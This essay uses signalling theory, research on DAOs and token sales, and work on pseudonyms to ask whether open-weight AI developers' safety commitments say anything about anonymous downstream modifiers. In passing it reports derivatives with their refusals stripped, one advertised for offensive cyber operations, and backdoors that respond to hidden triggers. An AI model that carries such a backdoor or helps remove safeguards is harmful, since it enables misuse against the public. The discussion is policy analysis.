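# Costly signals and open-weight AI models: can a developer's commitments vouch for anonymous downstream actors?

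## Costly signals, open entry and open-weight models

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it. The weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that most such releases are not "open source" in the strict sense, because the developer withholds the training code and data.

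Publishing weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall every copy. It also makes users harder to monitor. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its rules. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open weights generally allow no such central monitoring. Downstream actors, the people who modify, redistribute or deploy the model, do not have to make themselves known to the developer.

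Some developers nonetheless spend substantial sums to show that they take safety seriously, for instance by paying for pre-release tests or removing hazardous material from the training data. Does that expense give anyone reason to trust the strangers who later use the model, or the versions they make? Economists have a theory of when a costly act reveals a hidden quality. Other researchers have since applied it to online organisations that people can also join without permission, often without giving their real names.

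### From developer to end user

The Chinese company Z.ai trained the language model GLM-5.3 and then published its weights, which is the typical path for an open-weight model. Training is the expensive step (Bengio and colleagues put the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars), and during it the developer also teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also supply separate filters with the weights, but anyone who runs the model can switch them off.

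The weights then go to a hosting site. The main one is Hugging Face, which counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models (Hugging Face, 2026). A user can download a model, change it and upload the result, called a derivative. One common way to change a model is fine-tuning, which is further training on data that the modifier chooses. The modifier may want better medical notes, a model that writes in a neglected language, or a model that no longer refuses requests. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that in early October 2026 Hugging Face took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models that the same uploader had modified to refuse less stayed up, including a GLM-5.3 derivative with a claimed refusal rate of only 7.5% on harmful requests.

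The last person in the chain downloads the derivative and runs it on their own machine. Z.ai cannot see that person, and neither can Hugging Face once the download is over. Bengio and colleagues judge that taking a file down deters many casual users, but a motivated one can look for a copy elsewhere.

Most derivatives are more ordinary than this. Many are the same model in a more convenient form, for example with its parameters stored at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller computer. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, traced downloads from Hugging Face between 2020 and 2025 and found a layer of intermediaries between developers and users. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Models from companies fell from about 70% of downloads before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while those from users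 with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. An adopter of an open model will therefore often get it from someone other than its developer.

Nobody has a firm count of these versions. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's report from the same month, which Constellation Research quotes, gives 151,448, growing by roughly 180 to 210 a day. The total depends partly on what is counted. In March, Hugging Face had just over 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 if it included every model tagged with the name. A deeper problem is that records of which model descends from which depend heavily on what uploaders choose to declare. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) needed models of known descent to test its methods, and its most reliable evidence was a field in the model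 description where the uploader names the base model.

### Open entry and pseudonyms

A system is permissionless if anyone may take part without approval or identification. The fullest experiments with permissionless organisation are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO is a group that coordinates through tokens and rules that run as code on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Tokens are units on that ledger that members can hold and trade, and many DAOs also let members vote with them. Examples include Uniswap, which runs an exchange for digital currencies, and Gitcoin, which funds open-source software.

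People who work for DAOs often use a pseudonym, a name not tied to their legal identity. They may build up a record under it for years, or drop it at any time and start again. Allen, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *On costly signalling in DAOs*, observe that ordinary hiring checks such as degrees, past employers, references and face-to-face interviews work poorly in this setting, and they ask what costly acts could replace them.

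Open-weight models resemble DAOs in that strangers can take part without having to identify themselves. The parallel is weaker when it comes to signaling. A pseudonymous worker who signals to a DAO bears the cost and is trying to prove something about themselves, whereas a developer who makes a commitment bears the cost when the doubt is about downstream actors.

### How a cost can reveal a hidden quality

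Economists call a quality that one party to a deal knows and the other wants to know a "type", such as whether a used car is sound or a worker is able. Suppose half the applicants for a job are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. The employer will pay at most the average, 1.5. An applicant worth 2 who could earn 1.7 working alone will turn the job down. As such applicants leave, the average worth of those who remain falls towards 1. George Akerlof analysed this problem for used cars in 1970. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) gives the general form, in which good sellers withdraw whenever they value their own goods above the buyers' average valuation.

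The able applicant could announce that she is able, but so could everyone else. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they take no money or effort to make, whether true or false. Cheap talk can still be useful. The economist Michael Spence observed in his Nobel lecture (Spence (2001), *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*) that communication is fairly simple when both sides want accurate information to pass between them, but that markets with hidden quality usually lack this shared interest.

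*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. Anyone can add these tags, but people who want such a model can mostly believe them, because an uploader gains little by putting them on a model that still refuses. The word "safe" is less credible, because a careless or hostile uploader has at least as much reason to use it as a careful one.

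Where talk fails, the two remaining remedies are screening and signalling. In screening, the uninformed side moves first by offering a choice, and learns from what people pick. For example, an insurer that cannot see who is accident-prone may offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Customers who expect few accidents take the partial cover, and the others pay more for full cover. In signalling, the informed side moves first by doing something visible that would be too costly for a person of the wrong type.

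A developer that runs its model on its own servers can screen users by asking for identification or reserving some uses for customers who accept checks. A freely downloadable file is available to everyone on the same terms. Some developers require people to accept conditions or share information before downloading a model, and Longpre and colleagues found that these gated models made up a little over 3.6% of all downloads. However, the gate covers only the original page, and a copy posted elsewhere may have none.

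For signalling, the standard model is the one in Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*. Its applicants are again worth 1 or 2 to the employer. They can buy schooling in any amount *y*, which costs the first group *y* and the second group only *y*/2, counting effort and time as well as money. Schooling teaches them nothing useful (Spence assumes this to isolate the signal). Now suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least some level *y\** of schooling is worth 2 and that everyone else is worth 1, and pays accordingly. Nobody has a reason to buy any amount other than zero or exactly *y\**, so each applicant faces one comparison:

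- An applicant worth 1 ends up with 1 by skipping school and with 2 − *y\** by attending. Skipping is better if *y\** is more than 1.
- An applicant worth 2 ends up with 1 by skipping and with 2 − *y\**/2 by attending. Attending is better if *y\** is less than 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore divides the groups. At 1.5, an applicant from the first group would have 0.5 left after paying for school, so they prefer the plain wage of 1. An applicant from the second group would have 1.25 left, so they attend. The employer then finds that every schooled worker is worth 2 and every unschooled one is worth 1, which confirms the employer's belief, so the arrangement lasts. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different types act differently and an observer can tell them apart.

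The same model also has pooling outcomes, in which all types act alike. In one, the employer expects schooling to mean nothing and pays everybody 1.5, so nobody goes to school. Another is more awkward for anyone who hopes to read commitments as signals, because everyone bears the cost of schooling and the employer learns nothing from it. If the employer pays 1.5 to those with at least 0.4 units of schooling and only 1 to those with less, attending leaves the first group with 1.1 and the second with 1.3. Both are better than 1, so everyone attends. Spence remarks that such a requirement can survive for a long time without conveying any information.

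If schooling costs both groups the same amount *y*, every applicant makes the same comparison, between 1 and 2 − *y\**. Everybody attends if the threshold *y\** is below 1, nobody attends if it is above 1, and applicants are indifferent if it is exactly 1. Making the signal more costly doesn't help, because it raises the cost for both groups equally. The difference in cost between the groups matters much more than the size of the cost.

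Even when signalling costs differ between groups, a signal may not tell them apart. Spence considers schooling that comes only in lumps of 1 or 3 units. One unit doesn't deter the first group, whose members break even by getting it, and three units leave the second group with 0.5, which is worse than not signalling. Neither amount falls in the range that would separate the groups. Releasing a model's weights is also lumpy, since a developer can't publish them and then take back half.

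This condition is quite demanding when the signal is a developer's commitment. The commitment might cost a careless developer more than a careful one, in which case observers learn something about the developer. To sort the people downstream, it would have to make some action of theirs harder or more costly for the untrustworthy than for the trustworthy. If it doesn't change their costs, both groups face the same cost of zero, as in the equal-cost case.

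### What is to be trusted

"Can we trust this model?" combines at least four questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another. Spence similarly points out that a characteristic can work as a signal for some kinds of jobs but not others, because its cost may be related to one ability and not to another.

- The developer. The hidden quality here is care and honesty: whether the organisation ran the tests it describes, and whether it would hold back a model that failed them. Developers of large models are usually named organisations that release repeatedly, so they have a reputation to lose.
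- The published file. This is a fixed object with no intentions. Anyone can run tests on it, and a checksum will show whether a given copy is identical to the original. What stays hidden is behaviour that the tests miss, such as a backdoor, meaning a harmful response that only a particular trigger brings out.
- The derivative. This is a different file, and the tests of the original may no longer describe it. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in its tests after the removal of its safeguards, as 何 reports.
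- The person who made the derivative. Here the hidden quality is intention, and competence too.

Whether a modifier means well and whether the derivative is safe are separate questions. Well-meaning people often make safe derivatives, but they can also weaken a safeguard without noticing. Casper and colleagues cite work in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. Somebody with bad intentions can also pass on a safe file, perhaps to build a following. Hugging Face's October removal fits this distinction, whatever the company's reasons, because it took down one derivative and left up others from the same uploader.

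Even when a downstream company is known, its users may not know whose model it has built on. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Cursor confirmed the origin only after users noticed references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot backed Cursor's account and described the use as part of an authorised commercial partnership, and a Cursor executive said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model. So nothing illicit seems to have happened. But for a while Composer 2's users did not know that it was built on Moonshot's model, so they could not have considered Moonshot's commitments, good or bad,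 when deciding whether to use it.

### Who needs the answer

An adopter is someone choosing a derivative to use, such as a hospital or a programmer. Adopters have the advantage of being free to ignore uploaders. With more than 2 million models available, an adopter can consider only uploaders who have given costly evidence of care and lose little, even though this excludes many honest modifiers who never gave any. Adopters already pass over most models, though not necessarily for safety reasons. Hugging Face found that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models drew 49.6% of all downloads.

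Spence's employer is in much the same position. The employer treats silence as a sign of low quality and loses nothing by it, since anyone without schooling gets the lower wage. This works because every applicant wants the wage. Someone who wants to use a model to attack a hospital's computers is not applying for anything, and can download the weights, remove the refusals, publish nothing and stay anonymous.

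The public's question is therefore different. Suppose 1,000 people modify a model and ten of them mean harm. Of the other 990, 600 pay for a signal that the ten find too expensive. Everyone who sends the signal is honest, so an adopter who deals only with the 600 is well protected. But the public still faces the same ten people, and it has learned little about the 400 who didn't send the signal, 390 of whom are harmless.

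Actors like the ten already exist. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who make this material may want a small circle of buyers or fellow users to trust them, but they have no use for the public's trust.

The two questions overlap somewhat. If adopters and hosting sites favour versions with good evidence behind them, dangerous ones become harder to find, which should prevent some low-effort misuse. But the public sees much less of the results than adopters do. An employer in Spence's market learns after hiring how productive each worker is and can correct a mistaken belief about schooling. Adopters can similarly test a derivative and watch how it behaves in use. The public may learn of a harmful derivative only after it has caused harm, and Casper and colleagues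 note that it is difficult to establish who was responsible when a model has passed through several hands in several countries.

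## The view that anonymous participants can signal their own quality

Allen and colleagues are hopeful that pseudonymous participants can prove their quality to one another. They put the number of DAOs at about 50,000, of which roughly 2,500 had more than a million in assets. They think frauds and scams persist among DAOs because good ways of signalling quality are still scarce. They expect better ones to appear, since honest participants have a lot to gain from distinguishing themselves from impostors.

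Their paper is a research agenda with no data, so its examples illustrate how the idea might work but don't test it. The closest tests come from research on how new projects sell tokens to investors and on how DAOs vote.

### What open entry takes away

Degrees and references, which do little for a DAO, belong to a larger system of outside checks. Licensing bodies decide who may practise, and underwriters, venture capital funds and regulators do some of the checking for investors. Allen and colleagues note that industrial economies built these arrangements over hundreds of years. Signals also depend on them. A degree, for example, is informative only because a system of examination and certification backs it.

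A pseudonym separates a person from their credentials, because showing a degree certificate reveals the legal name on it. Licences are weaker signals when people work globally, because one country's authorities issue and enforce them. Anyone can join or leave at will, so nobody vets newcomers, and a cheat can leave before anyone imposes a penalty and easily return under another name.

Workers also have doubts about the DAO. It may be a scam or may fail, and it often pays partly in its own tokens. Suppose a programmer thinks that 1,000 of these tokens have an even chance of being worth $4,000 and will otherwise be worth nothing. The offer is worth about $2,000 to her. If the DAO can persuade her that the chance is three in four, the same tokens are worth about $3,000. A DAO that can prove its quality therefore hires better people without offering more tokens. Those people then improve the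 project, which makes its tokens even more attractive. DAOs also have to signal their quality to investors, members and regulators.

### Records and signals

Allen and colleagues regard several products and habits as costly signals. Whether each one is a signal in Spence's sense depends on who bears the cost and whether it would be higher for an impostor.

Dework is a marketplace where DAOs post tasks with a reward attached. When someone completes a task, the DAO issues a unique token that records the task, the DAO, the worker and the reviewer. Earning the token takes time and effort, although the reward compensates for some or all of it. An incompetent worker would take longer or fail the review, so the token is harder for them to earn. But the token is only as reliable as the reviewer. Any DAO can list tasks, so a person could in principle set up a DAO, post trivial jobs, complete them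 and approve their own work for little more than the transaction fees. Tokens from a respected DAO are much harder to get this way. Allen and colleagues therefore treat the quality of the DAO that someone has worked for as part of what the record conveys.

Coordinape divides a group's regular income according to what members think of one another's contributions. If the pot is fixed, whatever a member awards to one colleague is no longer available for another, so part of the cost falls on the person giving the endorsement. That makes the award more informative than a compliment. Somebody who had done little would also have to fool the people they worked with. But two members can avoid the cost of endorsing by agreeing to reward each other.

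SourceCred computes a score from a member's activity on the community's chat and discussion sites, including how long they have belonged and whether they keep taking part. A high score can bring privileges such as access to paid tasks. Allen and colleagues call the score a costly signal. Length of membership fits that description, because waiting is a greater burden for someone who plans to steal and leave than for someone who means to stay for years anyway. But posting takes about the same effort from honest and dishonest members, so much of the score measures presence rather than quality.

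Their example of cultural fluency fits the theory fairly well. Members greet each other with "gm" (good morning), use the right memes and display fashionable profile pictures. The cost is the risk of an embarrassing mistake, which is higher for outsiders than for insiders. Because memes date quickly, an impostor also has to keep up with new ones. Gandorfer and Micheler (2025), in *Decentralized Organizations*, similarly report that informal relationships and social norms do much to establish trust among DAO participants.

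Fluency shows that someone has spent time in the community, but dishonest people can spend time there too. Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, recount the case of SushiSwap, an exchange for digital currencies. Its founder and original developer, who used the pseudonym Chef Nomi, was as much an insider as anyone, but abruptly left and sold all of their tokens. The price plummeted and other investors lost money.

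### An unspent treasury

Many DAOs hold a treasury, a pool of tokens that pays for future work. Allen and colleagues argue that leaving a large treasury unspent is a costly signal of quality. The DAO gives up other uses of the money and risks its own token losing value. A strong project can afford this more easily than a weak one, and anyone can check the balance on the ledger.

The treasury also discourages members from breaking away. DAO code is often open source, so dissatisfied members can fork the project, which means copying the code and running it separately. But the fork starts with no money, because the ledger assigns the treasury to the original DAO's address and only that DAO's rules can release it. If 20 of 100 members want to leave a DAO with a $50 million treasury, they must give up their say over that money, so they will go only if they expect the new project to make up for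 it. A newcomer who sees a large treasury can therefore expect the community to stay together.

None of the studies below tests this argument, and there are two reasons for caution. DAOs can create their own tokens, so a treasury made up mostly of them may look large at the market price but have cost the DAO very little. An unspent treasury also shows the members' restraint only if they control it.

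### Who controls the vote

In most DAOs, each token carries one vote, and holders vote on matters including how to use the treasury. Han and colleagues collected votes from 570 DAOs between July 2020 and September 2024. On average, the three largest voters cast 67.6% of the votes on a proposal. The median number of voters was 28.

Other samples look similar. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined delegates, who vote on token holders' behalf. In the 52 DAOs with suitable data, the largest delegate had a median of about 42% of the delegated votes and the ten largest had about 98%. In roughly two-thirds of the DAOs with a known quorum (the minimum vote for a valid decision), the largest delegate could meet it alone. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) reviews earlier work, including an estimate that only about 6.3% of eligible voters take part. It also cites an analysis of 872 DAOs, in 7.54%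 of which the project's own contributors, including developers and administrators, had enough votes on average to decide the outcome by themselves.

An unspent treasury may reflect the restraint of three or four large holders rather than the quality of the community. This does not prove that large holders abuse their position.

Han and colleagues model when such restraint fails. A large holder, or "whale", can push through a proposal that benefits itself and damages the DAO. The whale weighs that benefit against the fall in value of the tokens it already holds and the cost of buying enough extra tokens to win and selling them afterwards. This trading cost rises faster than the amount traded, because large purchases and sales move the price.

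In a simplified case, a DAO's tokens are worth $10 million in total, the proposal would destroy 20% of that value, and winning takes half the votes. Trading an extra 20% of the tokens costs the whale $0.5 million, and the cost grows with the square of the amount.

| Whale's initial share | Loss on its own tokens | Cost of extra tokens | Private benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.2m | $2.0m | $2.2m |
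| 30% | $0.6m | $0.5m | $1.1m |
| 45% | $0.9m | $0.03m | $0.93m |
| 80% | $1.6m | $0 | $1.6m |

The most dangerous whale is the one with 45%, who is close to control but would bear less than half of the damage.

The data fit this pattern reasonably well. Han and colleagues measured concentration as the sum of voters' squared vote shares and compared each DAO with itself over time. When concentration was one standard deviation higher, the value of assets deposited with the DAO grew 3.9 percentage points less in the following week. The relationship flattened at very high concentration, as the model predicts. To get closer to cause and effect, they also studied 138 DAOs that gave away tokens, which spread the votes more widely, and found much the same. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide because DAOs choose when to give tokens away.

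Some DAOs give more votes to holders who lock up their tokens, for up to four years at the exchange Curve. This is closer to Spence's model than most of the examples above, since a lock burdens someone planning a quick exit much more than a patient holder. Han and colleagues found that weekly growth in deposits was 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points higher in DAOs whose voting used locked or otherwise staked tokens. Part of that difference could arise because locked tokens can themselves count as deposits, but the number of users also grew faster, by 3.5 to 5.7 points. The estimates are too large to describe a lasting effect, since an advantage of 5.6 points every week would compound to roughly seventeenfold in a year.

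It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from signalling. Holders who choose a long lock may reveal that they are patient, but once the tokens are locked, even an impatient holder has a reason to look after the project. The distinction hardly matters for a DAO because either mechanism protects it.

Having a stake and a recognised role is not enough to keep people honest. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) cites research by Cong and colleagues, who found that the managers of proposals trade on the information in them.

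### What token buyers respond to

Initial coin offerings provide a more direct test of costly signals. In these offerings, a project sells new tokens to the public, often before it has a working product. Founders can keep some of the tokens. Temple University's *Testing Finance Theories in the ICO Market* (2025) explains that this is costly because it leaves them fewer to sell.

That cost alone would not separate good projects from bad ones. Suppose a founder creates 100 tokens, each of which will eventually be worth $2 if the project is sound and $1 if it is weak. Keeping a token costs the founder $0.50 in either case, because the money comes later and is at risk. Investors pay $2 a token if the founder keeps at least 70, and $1 otherwise.

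- The founder of the sound project sells 30 tokens for $60 and keeps 70 that are worth $1.50 each after the cost of waiting. The total is $165, compared with $100 from selling everything at $1.
- The founder of the weak project also gets $60 for 30 tokens, but the other 70 are worth only $0.50 each after the cost of waiting. The total is $95, so it is better to sell everything for $100.

Waiting costs both founders the same, but the tokens they keep turn out to be worth different amounts. If investors required founders to keep only 50, the weak founder would make $125 by imitating the sound one, and the signal would fail. A fraudster whose tokens will be worth nothing is harder to deter, because being honest would earn nothing and pretending would earn $60. Keeping tokens should therefore be better at sorting weak projects from sound ones than at excluding fraud.

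Davydiuk, Gupta and Rosen (2023) tested the idea in *De-Crypto-ing Signals in Initial Coin Offerings*, using hand-collected data. Issuers that kept a larger fraction of their tokens were more successful in raising money and more likely to develop a working product. The second result is more important because buyers could not observe at the time of the sale whether an issuer would develop a working product. That result could arise without signalling, since founders who keep more tokens have more reason to finish the product. But Davydiuk and colleagues also found that retention was a stronger signal in crowded markets, where investors had less time to investigate, as one would expect if investors were using retention to judge quality.

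In *Initial Coin Offerings*, Howell, Niessner and Yermack (2018) looked beyond fundraising in a larger sample of more than 1,500 offerings, which together raised $12.9 billion. They counted an issuer as successful if it added staff and avoided failure. Success was associated with disclosure, credible commitment to the project and signals of quality. Together, these two papers are the best evidence for Allen and colleagues' view, although neither establishes how much the signals reveal quality and how much they change the founders' behaviour.

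Buyers also respond to signals that are easy to fake. Ante and Fiedler (2020), in *Cheap signals in security token offerings (STOs)*, studied 151 sales of tokens that legally count as securities, such as shares or debt. Projects with more Twitter followers and more team members on their websites raised more money, although Ante and Fiedler had hypothesized that investors would ignore signals that are easy to fake. Doubling the number of followers was associated with roughly 11% to 25% more funding, a range that covers the differing coefficients in the paper's text and table. Followers can be bought, and claims about staff can also be false. Ante and Fiedler quote the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who said that most of its supposed employees on LinkedIn were fake.

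This evidence suggests a problem but does not prove one. A project may have many followers because people like it, and Ante and Fiedler did not measure whether the heavily followed projects turned out worse. All 151 projects had raised money, and only three showed signs of failure. Their method also discards weak variables one at a time, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger. At least one signal that takes little effort, listing more advisers, did not help.

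Momtaz (2019), in *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard*, gives a reason why issuers might exaggerate: no institution in these markets checked their signals before the sale or punished them afterwards if the signals proved misleading. Without checks, issuers can easily fake signals that ought to be hard to fake.

### Who builds the signalling systems

Somebody therefore has to provide the checking. Allen and colleagues conjecture that entrepreneurs will, because a firm that solves the problem can charge for the solution. They cite Dework, Coordinape and SourceCred as evidence that this has begun.

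Allen and colleagues also explain why there might be too little signalling. A good reputation system benefits workers, DAOs, investors and regulators, but each would prefer that someone else pay for it. A DAO that discovers an effective signal loses part of its reward when other good DAOs copy it, although observers lose nothing. If bad DAOs can copy it just as easily, the signal no longer distinguishes good DAOs from bad ones. Allen and colleagues doubt that private firms alone would build enough signalling systems. They also doubt that governments would do better, partly because those who profit from existing credentials would resist. They suggest that communities could fund these systems with the tools DAOs already use to vote and share out payments.

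Freelance analysts rated initial coin offerings, so people did step in to judge quality, much as the conjecture predicts. But Barth, Laturnus and colleagues (2023), in *Conflicted Analysts and Initial Coin Offerings*, found that reciprocal dealings between analysts and members of the issuing teams biased the ratings. The analysts had reasons to rate generously, and so do the peers who give awards in Coordinape.

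Even in a reliable system, the absence of a signal can be hard to interpret, because of what economists call countersignalling. In the version that Allen and colleagues take from Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, projects are of low, medium or high quality, and observers have some rough information about them besides the signal. High-quality projects can rely on this information to distinguish them from low-quality ones. Medium-quality projects can't, so they send the costly signal. High-quality projects may then prefer not to send it, because it would only group them with the medium-quality ones. A project that sends no signal could therefore be of either high or low quality.

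Allen and colleagues interpret Uber's defiance of local taxi licensing as a display of power and determination that helped attract drivers, and they expect some decentralised exchanges to behave the same way. They add that expensive and conspicuous obedience to the law can also signal strength. Both may be true in different markets, but they then need to specify in advance which to expect where. So far they say only that defiance is more likely where one platform can take most of the market.

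### Whose quality the signal shows

In all of these cases the sender, like Spence's job applicants, wants something from the people who see the signal. A worker wants the next task, a founder wants investors' money, and a DAO wants staff who will accept its tokens. The sender also keeps a name, or at least a ledger address, under which completed tasks, peer awards and locked tokens can accumulate. Someone who abandoned the name after each deal would have no such record to show.

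The signal is also evidence only about its sender. A founder who keeps 70% of the tokens has put money behind one project, and investors learn nothing from this about a stranger who later copies its code. The treasury, which Allen and colleagues take as evidence about a whole community, works by giving each member something to lose by leaving. A stranger who copies the code without ever having joined has no share to lose, and neither does someone who downloads a model's weights. Either would have to earn trust with a costly signal of their own.

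## The limit that free identities place on trust

A good record under a pseudonym is a reason to trust someone only if they would lose something by abandoning the name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows that quite a lot of cooperation can survive when a new name is free, but sustaining it leaves honest newcomers worse off.

### A game with names

The game pairs players at random in each period. Each player either cooperates or defects, meaning that they act selfishly at the other's expense. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

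| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting pays 1 more than cooperating. But if both defect they get nothing, whereas both get 1 if they cooperate.

After each period, a fixed share of the players leaves for reasons unrelated to the game, and the same number arrive. The examples below use a share of 10%, so a player stays for ten periods on average. Players see only the name their partner is using, but a public record shows everything done under that name.

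Suppose first that nobody can change their name. Players can then follow a rule of defecting against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else. A player who breaks the rule gains 1 now. The player has a 90% chance of still being in the game next period, when their partner will defect and they will lose 2. The expected loss of 1.8 is larger than the gain of 1, so it is best to cooperate. Everybody earns 1 per period, or about 10 over a lifetime.

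If new names are free, the offender escapes the punishment. They defect, collect 2, take a new name and meet another partner who cooperates with newcomers. They can repeat this every period, leaving each partner with −1. Every other player has the same incentive, so the rule no longer sustains cooperation.

In principle, a much harsher rule would restore cooperation. If everyone defects forever after a single defection by anyone, a new name doesn't help, because it is treated like all the others. Nobody then wants to defect first. But one mistake ends cooperation permanently, and people do press the wrong key, or lose their connection mid-game and seem to have quit because they were losing. Friedman and Resnick also expect that somebody would destroy such a system for fun.

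A more forgiving version, in which everyone defects for a fixed time and then resumes cooperating, fails in a large population. If 10,000 players each make a mistake once in a thousand periods, they will make about ten mistakes per period. The chance of a period without any is less than 1 in 20,000, so the punishment would hardly ever stop.

### Why newcomers pay

Treating newcomers badly does deter cheating. Veterans cooperate with one another, and newcomers cooperate with everyone, but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers. A veteran who cheats and takes a new name is treated as a newcomer again. At 10% turnover, veterans need to defect against newcomers in about 58% of periods to make cheating unprofitable. This lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95 per period, a loss of roughly half a point over each player's lifetime.

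Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues" and give several real examples. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer at once. When strangers trade cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation has to send their card first and hope the other reciprocates.

Their main theorem is that this loss is unavoidable. In a large population with turnover below 30% and a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than making newcomers pay dues. Veterans must expect, on average, to do enough better than newcomers that starting over is unattractive, or someone will defect and return under a new name. The least wasteful way to create that difference is for veterans to take from newcomers. When a veteran defects against a cooperating newcomer, the newcomer loses 2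 and the veteran gains 1, so the difference between them grows by 3 while the group loses only 1. Letting newcomers start with low stakes and build up slowly is more wasteful, because nobody gains what the newcomers give up.

As long as uploaders can easily take new names, an adopter can't tell an honest first-time uploader from an offender who has come back under a different one. Passing over unknown uploaders therefore isn't necessarily unfair or lazy.

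### Charging for a name

An entry fee makes the dues explicit. A player who defects and renames gains 1 but has a 90% chance of having to pay the fee again. To deter this, the fee must be at least 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. Veterans can then treat newcomers well, and newcomers who expect to earn 10 will still pay 1.11 to join.

But people differ in how much a fee hurts them. Friedman and Resnick consider wealthy players for whom money matters only a hundredth as much as it does for poor ones. To a wealthy player, a fee of 1.11 feels like 0.011, so they will cheat and pay it again. Deterring them takes a fee of about 111, but poor players can't expect to earn more than 10 from the game, so a fee that high keeps them away. Any fee that poor players would accept is therefore too small to deter the wealthy.

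Fees also exclude people who don't expect to stay long. Somebody who will play only once earns at most 1 if everyone cooperates, and won't pay a fee of 1.11 to join. The operator could share out the fees among the players to repay them over time, but those who leave early would still lose money, and others would have a reason to stay just to collect. The operator could instead require deposits, though Friedman and Resnick point out that some authority would have to decide when a player forfeits one.

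### One pseudonym per person

Friedman and Resnick prefer a different remedy, in which a trusted intermediary issues each person a single, unreplaceable pseudonym for a particular setting, such as a group of support forums. People can still use throwaway names, but everyone defects against those who do. A person who means to cooperate loses nothing by taking the permanent name, while a person who plans to cheat and return under a new one gives up the chance to do so. Taking the name is therefore a signal in Spence's sense, and it works regardless of wealth. The scheme restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes.

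The intermediary has to know who is applying, but it should not learn which pseudonym the applicant gets. Friedman and Resnick solve this with a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, which they explain using carbon paper. The applicant writes her new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. She then opens the envelope and has a certified pseudonym that the intermediary has never seen. She should wait before using it, or the intermediary could guess from the timing that it is hers.

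Somebody also has to decide how many of a person's activities one pseudonym should cover. Covering more of them makes a bad reputation follow the person to more places, but it also links activities that people have good reason to keep separate, such as membership of an Alcoholics Anonymous group and everything else they do online.

### One person posing as many

Free names also allow one person to use many at once. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* analysed this problem for networks that protect data by storing copies on several machines. The copies offer little protection if one operator secretly controls all the machines.

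One defence is to give each applicant a task that uses up most of an ordinary machine's capacity. But an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can pass as 50 members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of members by reusing the same machine for each test.

Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem either. If five members must vouch for each newcomer, an attacker who gets in under five names can use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions, including that everyone has nearly equal resources and is tested at the same time.

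This is why counting supporters is unreliable where anyone can join. A thousand recommendations for a derivative would be strong evidence from a thousand people, but they are almost worthless if the uploader wrote them all. Friedman and Resnick leave this problem aside. In their game the public record is accurate and players can't choose their partners, so nobody can build a reputation by dealing with their own accounts.

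A central authority still has to establish that each applicant is a different person. As *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes, Douceur offers no method for this, and in practice it takes a manual or in-person check.

### Verified pseudonyms

Proof-of-personhood methods check that a distinct human being is behind an account. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose that issuers such as governments give each eligible person at most one credential. The holder could use it to obtain a separate pseudonym at each service, and neither the services nor the issuer could connect those pseudonyms. A forum could then ban someone and keep them out without learning who they are. Adler and colleagues want this partly because AI makes fake people cheaper to create and more convincing, and they mention open-weight models as one reason large-scale misuse is becoming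 harder to prevent. Their credentials rely on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

Makridis (2026) proposes adding non-transferable credentials that record a person's good standing in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*. If reputations are for sale, a cheat can buy one, or sell their own before leaving. A non-transferable credential prevents both, unless the holder hands over the whole account, and it gives veterans more to lose. It doesn't eliminate dues entirely, because newcomers go without any privileges that a community reserves for members in good standing.

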